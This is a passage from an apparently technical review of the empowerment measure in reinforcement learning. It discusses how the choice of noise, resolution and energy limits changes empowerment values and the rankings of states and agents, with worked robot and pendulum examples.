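In their 2012 study, Salge and colleagues mapped the pendulum's one-step empowerment using 36 bins for the angle and varying the number of bins for the speed. When they ignored the speed, the map was a simple wave. Two speed bins, one for each direction of movement, added some structure. With 20 speed bins, the map resembled the one they obtained with Jung and colleagues' method, which assumes Gaussian noise.

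They took this as evidence that the Gaussian method was more accurate, and expected more speed bins to make the maps even more alike. For a pendulum without noise, that can be true only up to a point, because sufficiently narrow bins would give every state the same value. The maps may be alike only because the bins and the assumed noise had similar resolutions. When the reachable range is wide, a bin of width w has the same effect on the count as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of w/4.13, so the 10-degree angle bins correspond to 2.4 degrees of noise.

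Salge and colleagues point out that bins are the right model when the sensor itself reports only whole steps. Otherwise, bins are a modelling choice, much like noise. Takahashi and Hayashi, who define a related measure of learning, accept either a fixed set of bins or a noise model of the same scale.

### Bounds on the error

Engineers who design safety-critical controllers often know how large a disturbance can get but not how likely each size is. *A Nonstochastic Information Theory for Communication and State Estimation* (Nair, 2011) addresses this case by describing each unknown quantity only by the range of values it can take. To measure how much information a reading gives about an action, one divides the possible actions into as many groups as possible while still being able to tell the group with certainty from every possible reading. The information is the logarithm of the number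 of groups. Nair proved that the highest rate of such information through a channel equals its zero-error capacity, which is the highest rate at which the channel can carry messages with no risk of error.

Suppose a robot's position reading may be off by up to 0.1 units in either direction. If the robot uses 50 stopping points slightly more than 0.2 units apart on a 10-unit rail, every reading identifies one of them, which gives log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits. If it uses every point on the rail, the possible readings of neighbouring points overlap all the way along, so they form a single group and the information is zero. A version of empowerment based on this measure would therefore have to search for the best set of stopping points. The error bound replaces the noise variance, and the value again grows without limit as the bound shrinks to zero.

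Nair's paper also describes an older measure of uncertainty, the logarithm of a range's volume. One earlier definition of information subtracts from it the logarithm of the largest volume that could still be possible after a reading. For the rail, this gives log₂ 10 − log₂ 0.2, which is again 5.64 bits. The subtraction makes the result independent of the unit of length. C-STEP omits the subtracted term, so it needs a chosen unit of length instead of an error bound.

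Considering only the worst case can be a disadvantage. The robot in the corridor, whose wheels slipped half the time, had a capacity of 0.585 bits. In Nair's theory its capacity is zero, because any command might leave it in the same cell, and it would still be zero if the wheels slipped once in a million attempts.

Gaussian noise causes the same problem because it has no maximum, so any reading could follow any action. Ranade and Sahai similarly found that the zero-error version of their control capacity is zero whenever the random factor in the motor's effect has no bound. A modeller who wants a worst-case measure must therefore cut the noise off. Moving the cutoff from three standard deviations to four makes the resolution a third coarser.

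Lim and Franceschetti (2015), in *Information Without Rolling Dice*, compared the worst-case approach with Shannon's. They considered signals with limited energy E and a disturbance that can move a signal by any distance up to ε. Two signals at least 2ε apart can then always be distinguished, and E/ε² serves as the signal-to-noise ratio. For long signals with a ratio of 100, their results give between 2.32 and 3.01 bits per dimension, compared with 3.33 bits from Shannon's formula. Allowing a small fraction of the possible received signals to be ambiguous raises the range to between 3.32 and 3.46 bits.

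Rankings can reverse here too, without any probabilities. Suppose the robot arm's two commands must always satisfy a₁² + a₂² ≤ 1. In state A, the hand can then reach any point on a line 4 units long, and in state B any point in a disc with a radius of 1. Counting points at least 2ε apart gives:

| Error bound ε | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 points | 2 points |
| 0.1 | 21 points | at least 81 points |

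In *Non-Stochastic Information Theory*, Rangi and Franceschetti (2019) extended Nair's measure to allow some decoding errors and proved that the extended measure's maximum equals the capacity with limited ambiguity. Their version is less strict, but the modeller has to choose both the size of the disturbance and the amount of ambiguity to allow.

### Distance instead of information

Mutual information does not depend on how far apart outcomes are, so without noise it is infinite for a rail of any length. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) replaces it with the Wasserstein distance between the actual joint distribution of two quantities and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other.

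If probability can move between outcomes but not between commands, the measure for a noiseless robot equals the average distance between the outcomes of two independently chosen commands. When all stopping points on a rail are equally likely, this is a third of the rail's length, or a third of a metre on a one-metre rail and a third of a micrometre on a one-micrometre rail.

This measure does not require a choice of noise level, so no assumption about resolution can change how it ranks states. Changing the unit of length does not change the ranking either, because it multiplies all the values by the same factor. Under the same limit on commands as before, the measure's largest value is 2 in state A and 1.27 in state B.

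But this measure no longer counts options. On the rail, the robot maximises it by using only the two ends, each half the time, which gives half a metre. A robot that could stop only at the two ends would therefore score as high as one that could stop anywhere. The measure also still requires a choice of how to weigh different kinds of reading against each other. In the cart example, where state C gives control over position and state D over speed, measuring position in decimetres instead of metres would still move state C ahead of state D.

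*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) trains agents to learn a range of skills without task rewards. It defines the distance between two states as the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one to the other, so the distance does not depend on the units of the readings. A network maps each state to a point in a small space, where states one step apart may be at most one unit apart. Each skill is a direction in this space, and the agent earns a reward for moving in that direction. The method was the first of its kind to discover varied ways of moving for a simulated quadruped and a simulated humanoid from camera images alone.

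This distance is measured in time steps, so it depends on the action limits. With unlimited actions, a robot on a rail could reach every point in one step, and all points would be equally far apart. A robot that covers a metre per step and one that covers a centimetre per step can both get ten steps away in ten steps, so if this distance replaced empowerment, it would reflect obstacles and dead ends but not the strength of the motors.

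Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA still relies on mutual information. METRA's program limits the average squared length of steps in the learned space, rather than the length of every step, and this average equals exactly 1 at the optimum. They show that with this limit, the network's training objective is approximately a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and changes of state. Their own method uses such a bound directly and performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks.

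The limit has the same form as a power budget and affects the bound similarly. If the skills are directions in a plane, an average squared length of 1 caps the bound at 1.10 bits per step, even in a noiseless system where the true mutual information is infinite. An average squared length of 100 would raise the cap to 2.97 bits.

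## Whether the scale is a fact about the agent or a choice of the modeller

The noise and action limits behind an empowerment value could come from the agent's own body, from the differences that matter to it, or from a convention among researchers. These sources give different answers about which state, or which agent, has more empowerment.

### Limits as part of the agent

In their 2012 discussion, Salge and colleagues argue that the limits belong to the agent. Changing the sensor resolution, the motor strength or the horizon changes the true empowerment as well as the estimate. A strong agent may have a different empowerment map from a weak one, and a program that assumes other limits computes the empowerment "for a different system". On this view, the ranking reversal is not a defect, because a robot with a better sensor is a different agent. An engineer could settle any dispute about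 the scale by measuring the sensors and motors.

The pendulum experiment in the same paper does not meet this standard. Salge and colleagues call the power budget P an actual parameter of the pendulum, but they also say it need not be physical, and they set the noise variance N to one. Only the ratio P/N affects the ranking, so measuring P would not help as long as N is assumed.

### The Tragedy of the Greek Gods

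In their survey, Salge and colleagues argue that an agent needs limits for its empowerment map to have any structure. They call the problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". All-knowing, all-powerful beings have no reason to prefer one state to another, so they must act through avatars with limited knowledge and power, as the gods did in the Trojan War.

An agent that can reach every cell of a maze from every other has the same empowerment everywhere. Empowerment also becomes uniform if the agent can sense too much. Suppose the agent in the ten-by-ten maze could sense every action it had taken as well as its position. Each of the 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five actions would then produce a different reading, so five-step empowerment would be 11.61 bits everywhere, even in the most cramped cell, from which the agent can reach only 10 others. In both cases, empowerment reaches its upper limit,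 which is the smaller of the maximum entropy of the readings and that of the action sequences.

In continuous systems, differences in empowerment between states persist as sensors improve. If a robot can reach 10 metres of rail from one state and 20 metres from another, the difference is about one bit at every small noise level. It disappears only when the noise is exactly zero and both values are infinite. With a finite list of actions, it disappears sooner, because both states reach the cap set by the number of actions. Giving the robot more power gradually reduces the differences between states in a bounded world. Once it can get anywhere in a building within the horizon, all starting points have the same reachable set.

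The argument shows that an agent needs some limits, but not that they must be its real ones. A god who picks an avatar chooses limits. The survey leaves the right level of power and resolution as an open research question. It also recommends choosing limits for their effect on behaviour. For example, a programmer could make an agent concentrate on changing its location by computing empowerment from a location sensor alone.

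Another example in the survey is a method by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv for long horizons. At each stage, the method keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most to empowerment, then extends them. Adding a little noise improves the selection by favouring sequences that end far apart, which open up a wider range of behaviour. Without noise, two sequences that end close together count as much as two that end far apart. The modeller adds the noise to make distance count, whatever the agent's sensors are like.

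### Simulated agents and very precise ones

According to the survey, a deterministic simulation has "no natural noise level". *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses such a simulation, in which an agent controls a pole on a cart. The program adds Gaussian noise to the four readings only when it computes empowerment. It also holds each of three successive actions for ten time steps, so that empowerment differs meaningfully between states.

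The paper reports a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and cites earlier work for the value, apparently by Jung and colleagues. But Jung and colleagues used a variance of 0.01 for their pendulum and acrobot, which is a standard deviation of 0.1. If the program used the printed number, its resolution was ten times finer than theirs. No measurement of the simulated cart could show which value is correct.

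If a simulation models a particular robot, an engineer can measure the real robot's noise. This is not possible for a character in a computer game, because no real machine corresponds to it.

A real robot's noise may be far smaller than any difference that matters for its task. The robot in the earlier example can reach a strip of 10 by 0.1 units in a passage, or a square of 1.5 by 1.5 units in a room. If the units are metres and its position sensor is accurate to a millimetre, the room has the higher empowerment, 17.0 bits to 15.8, because at such a fine resolution empowerment depends on the area, and the room's area is larger. But if the robot delivers parcels to points on a 40-centimetre grid, it can serve 26 points from the passage and only 16 from the room. Its real noise therefore gives the wrong ranking for this job, and a more accurate sensor would not correct it.

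### Unlimited empowerment in a tiny ball

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Myers, Levine and Eysenbach prove that this gap between information and usefulness has no limit. They start with an agent that has K skills, where a skill is a way of acting that the agent commits to at the start. Each skill takes the agent in one step to its own target state, where it stays. Someone then observes the agent at a random time, when it has reached its target with probability γ. The target identifies the skill, so if all skills are equally likely, the mutual information is

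I = γ log₂ K.

This calculation doesn't depend on where the targets are, so Ji and colleagues can place them all inside a ball of radius ε. If the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills then differ by at most 2γε. The factor γ appears because the skills differ only after the agent leaves the start.

For γ = 0.9 and a ball with a radius of one millimetre, 1,024 skills give 9 bits and about a million skills give 18 bits. If the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, choosing the best skill instead of the worst gains at most 0.0018 units of reward in both cases. In a continuous space the ball contains infinitely many possible targets, so empowerment can be infinite while the possible gain stays the same.

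Ji and colleagues conclude that empowerment needs a new formulation that accounts for how rewards vary across states. They do not propose a noise level, but a modeller could use their example to choose one. If differences under about 10 centimetres are unimportant, the modeller can assume Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The agent in the one-millimetre ball then has an empowerment of at most 0.00007 bits, however many skills it has.

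### Why finite state spaces are different

For a finite list of states, Ji and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average reward an agent gains from its skills. They draw a random reward for each state independently, with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the number of states. With this variance, splitting every state into two halves does not change the distribution of a skill's reward, if the skill is equally likely to end in either half. The agent learns the rewards and picks its best skill. On average, it gains at least 0.34 units of reward for every bit of mutual information between its skills and the later state.

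This is a lower bound, and it is loose when there are many states. If we ignore the time the agent spends at the start, an agent that can reach any of four targets with certainty has 2 bits of empowerment. The theorem guarantees a gain of 0.69, and the actual average gain is 2.06. With 16 targets, the agent has 4 bits, the guaranteed gain is 1.37, and the actual average is 7.06.

Under the bound, a state with more information can still be the less useful one. Ji and colleagues compare an agent that can reach either of two targets with certainty and one that can aim at any of three targets, hits the chosen one 77% of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two. The agent with two targets has 1 bit and an average gain of 0.80, while the agent with three has 0.57 bits and an average gain of 0.95. Part of this difference arises because their rule assigns a larger reward variance to the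 case with three targets. With a variance of 1 in both cases, the gains are 0.56 and 0.55, so the agent with more information gains slightly more. But if the agent with three targets hits 80% of the time, still with a variance of 1, it has 0.66 bits and a gain of 0.59, which is again more gain with less information.

The positive result depends on every state having an independent reward, so the modeller's choice of states determines which differences can matter. If the modeller divided one target into a thousand neighbouring positions, the theorem would treat their rewards as unrelated, although under a smooth reward they would all be worth nearly the same.

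Even a well-chosen list of states does not guarantee that empowerment is useful. Ji and colleagues also construct finite systems with arbitrarily high empowerment and no gain, by assuming rewards that vary only in ways the skills cannot exploit. For example, a robot that can choose among a thousand shelves gains nothing from the choice if all the shelves always hold the same thing.

### Choosing the noise by what matters

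Matching the noise to what matters would avoid the tiny ball, but it would make empowerment less independent of the task, which was part of its appeal. The survey describes empowerment as independent of any task, apart from "minor niche-dependent parameters". For the parcel robot, the resolution is not a minor parameter, because it determines whether the passage or the room ranks first.

A single resolution may also not suit every part of the same world. A millimetre doesn't matter when a robot is in the middle of a hall, but it decides whether the robot can put a key into a lock. The 2γε bound assumes that the reward changes slowly, so it does not apply to the lock. If the reward could change by 1,000 units per metre, the bound for the one-millimetre ball would be 1.8 units instead of 0.0018.

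A modeller could respond by assuming less noise near the lock. But a modeller who can set the noise separately in each state can give any positive empowerment to any state where actions have an effect, and so can produce any ranking of those states. The ranking would then express the modeller's goals, which would be simpler to state directly. Choosing the scale by importance is easier to defend when the modeller picks one rough scale for the whole task before seeing the map.

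### A stated convention

Takahashi and Hayashi require researchers to report the rounding or noise model they chose and to use the same one for every system they compare. They do not look for a correct scale, and the resulting numbers are relative to a benchmark, not universal. Their checklist also covers the horizon, energy accounting, sampling period, estimation method and time taken.

Instead of a power budget, they limit the average energy that the agent uses. If c(a) is the energy cost of an action sequence a, the empowerment available for E₀ joules is

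C(E₀) = max I(A;S′), over all p(a) for which the average of c(A) is at most E₀.

Computing empowerment C(E) for a range of energy budgets E gives a curve. Dividing C(E₀) by E₀ gives empowerment per joule at a chosen budget E₀. Energy also provides a common unit for different motors. The usual power budget gives a newton of drive force and a newton-metre of arm torque equal weight, whereas an energy budget weights them by how many joules they use.

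The ratio can be misleading without the curve. Suppose that each joule a motor spends adds 1 to the signal-to-noise ratio, so C = ½ log₂(1 + E₀), and that the robot's electronics use another joule whether it moves or not:

| Energy for movement | Empowerment | Bits per joule of movement | Bits per joule in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 joules | 0.007 bits | 0.72 | 0.007 |
| 1 joule | 0.50 bits | 0.50 | 0.25 |
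| 100 joules | 3.33 bits | 0.033 | 0.033 |

If only the energy used for movement is counted, the most efficient robot hardly moves. If the electronics are included, efficiency is highest at about 1.7 joules of movement. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend reporting the curve first and counting all the energy the robot uses, including computing and sensing. They also warn that actions that use no energy, such as waiting while the surroundings change by themselves, can make influence appear to require none.

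The energy cost determines the limit on actions but not the noise. Doubling the assumed noise variance in this example would still halve the signal-to-noise ratio at every budget. Takahashi and Hayashi mention a physical reference value, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of memory, which corresponds to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature. But they apply it to control only for a fixed resolution, so it cannot determine the resolution. They give a numerical example for learning in language models but not for empowerment.

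### Comparing two agents

The survey holds that empowerment values remain comparable even if an agent's body changes completely. It repeats Klyubin and colleagues' examples of money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium, all of which empowerment would treat alike. Salge and colleagues also hypothesise that evolution increases the average empowerment of organisms, and testing this would require comparing different bodies.

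Consider two robots on rails. The long-range robot can reach any point on 10 metres of rail, and its position sensor has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The precise robot can reach only one metre, but its sensor has a standard deviation of one millimetre. Their approximate empowerment depends on which noise one uses:

| Noise | Long-range robot | Precise robot |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot's own | 4.6 bits | 7.9 bits |
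| 1 millimetre for both | 11.2 bits | 7.9 bits |
| 10 centimetres for both | 4.6 bits | 1.4 to 1.8 bits |
| Each robot's own, plus 1 millimetre | 4.6 bits | 7.4 bits |
| Each robot's own, plus 10 centimetres | 4.1 bits | 1.4 to 1.8 bits |

In the last two rows, the extra noise is independent of the sensor noise, so their variances add. The extra noise represents a tolerance, a size below which differences do not matter.

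If the scale belongs to the agent, each robot's own noise should set it, and the precise robot has more empowerment. The main objection is that the two values then measure different things. A microscope stage that travels one millimetre with an error of 10 micrometres would score 4.6 bits, the same as the long-range robot, although the two can affect almost none of the same things.

The objection is weaker when the two agents share a world and differ only slightly. In one experiment that the survey describes, Klyubin and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to place an agent's sensors on a grid where the concentration of a marker substance fell with distance from a centre. The reading was the index of the sensor that detected the highest concentration. Near the centre, the best sensors clustered around it, while far away they spread into a line that mainly indicated direction. There were finitely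 many possible readings, so the comparison needed no assumption about noise, but the researchers added a small penalty per sensor to keep the solutions from degenerating.

If the scale should reflect what matters, which robot ranks higher depends on the tolerance. The two tie at a tolerance of one centimetre. The precise robot has more empowerment below that, and the long-range robot has more above it. A buyer who knows the robot's tasks well enough can set the tolerance, but may do better to compare the robots' expected performance directly. As the agents with two and three targets show, more information does not guarantee a higher reward, even when the list of relevant states is right.

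Under Takahashi and Hayashi's rule, the comparison is valid for any noise model that is stated and the same for both robots. With the same total noise, the long-range robot always has higher empowerment, because it can reach ten times as much rail. But this removes the difference between their sensors, which is part of what empowerment is supposed to measure. With one millimetre of noise, the long-range robot gets 11.2 bits, but its real sensor can deliver only 4.6. If one robot had a camera and the other a microphone, their readings would have no common noise to hold fixed. Takahashi and Hayashi allow researchers to use the full state of the environment instead of the readings, as long as they say so, but this also leaves out the sensors.

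Adding the same tolerance to each robot's own noise avoids counting differences that the robot cannot sense. The robot's real noise, which can be measured, is then the lower limit on the total noise, and the modeller chooses only how much to add. That choice still determines which robot has the higher empowerment here, since raising the tolerance from 1 millimetre to 10 centimetres puts the long-range robot ahead.
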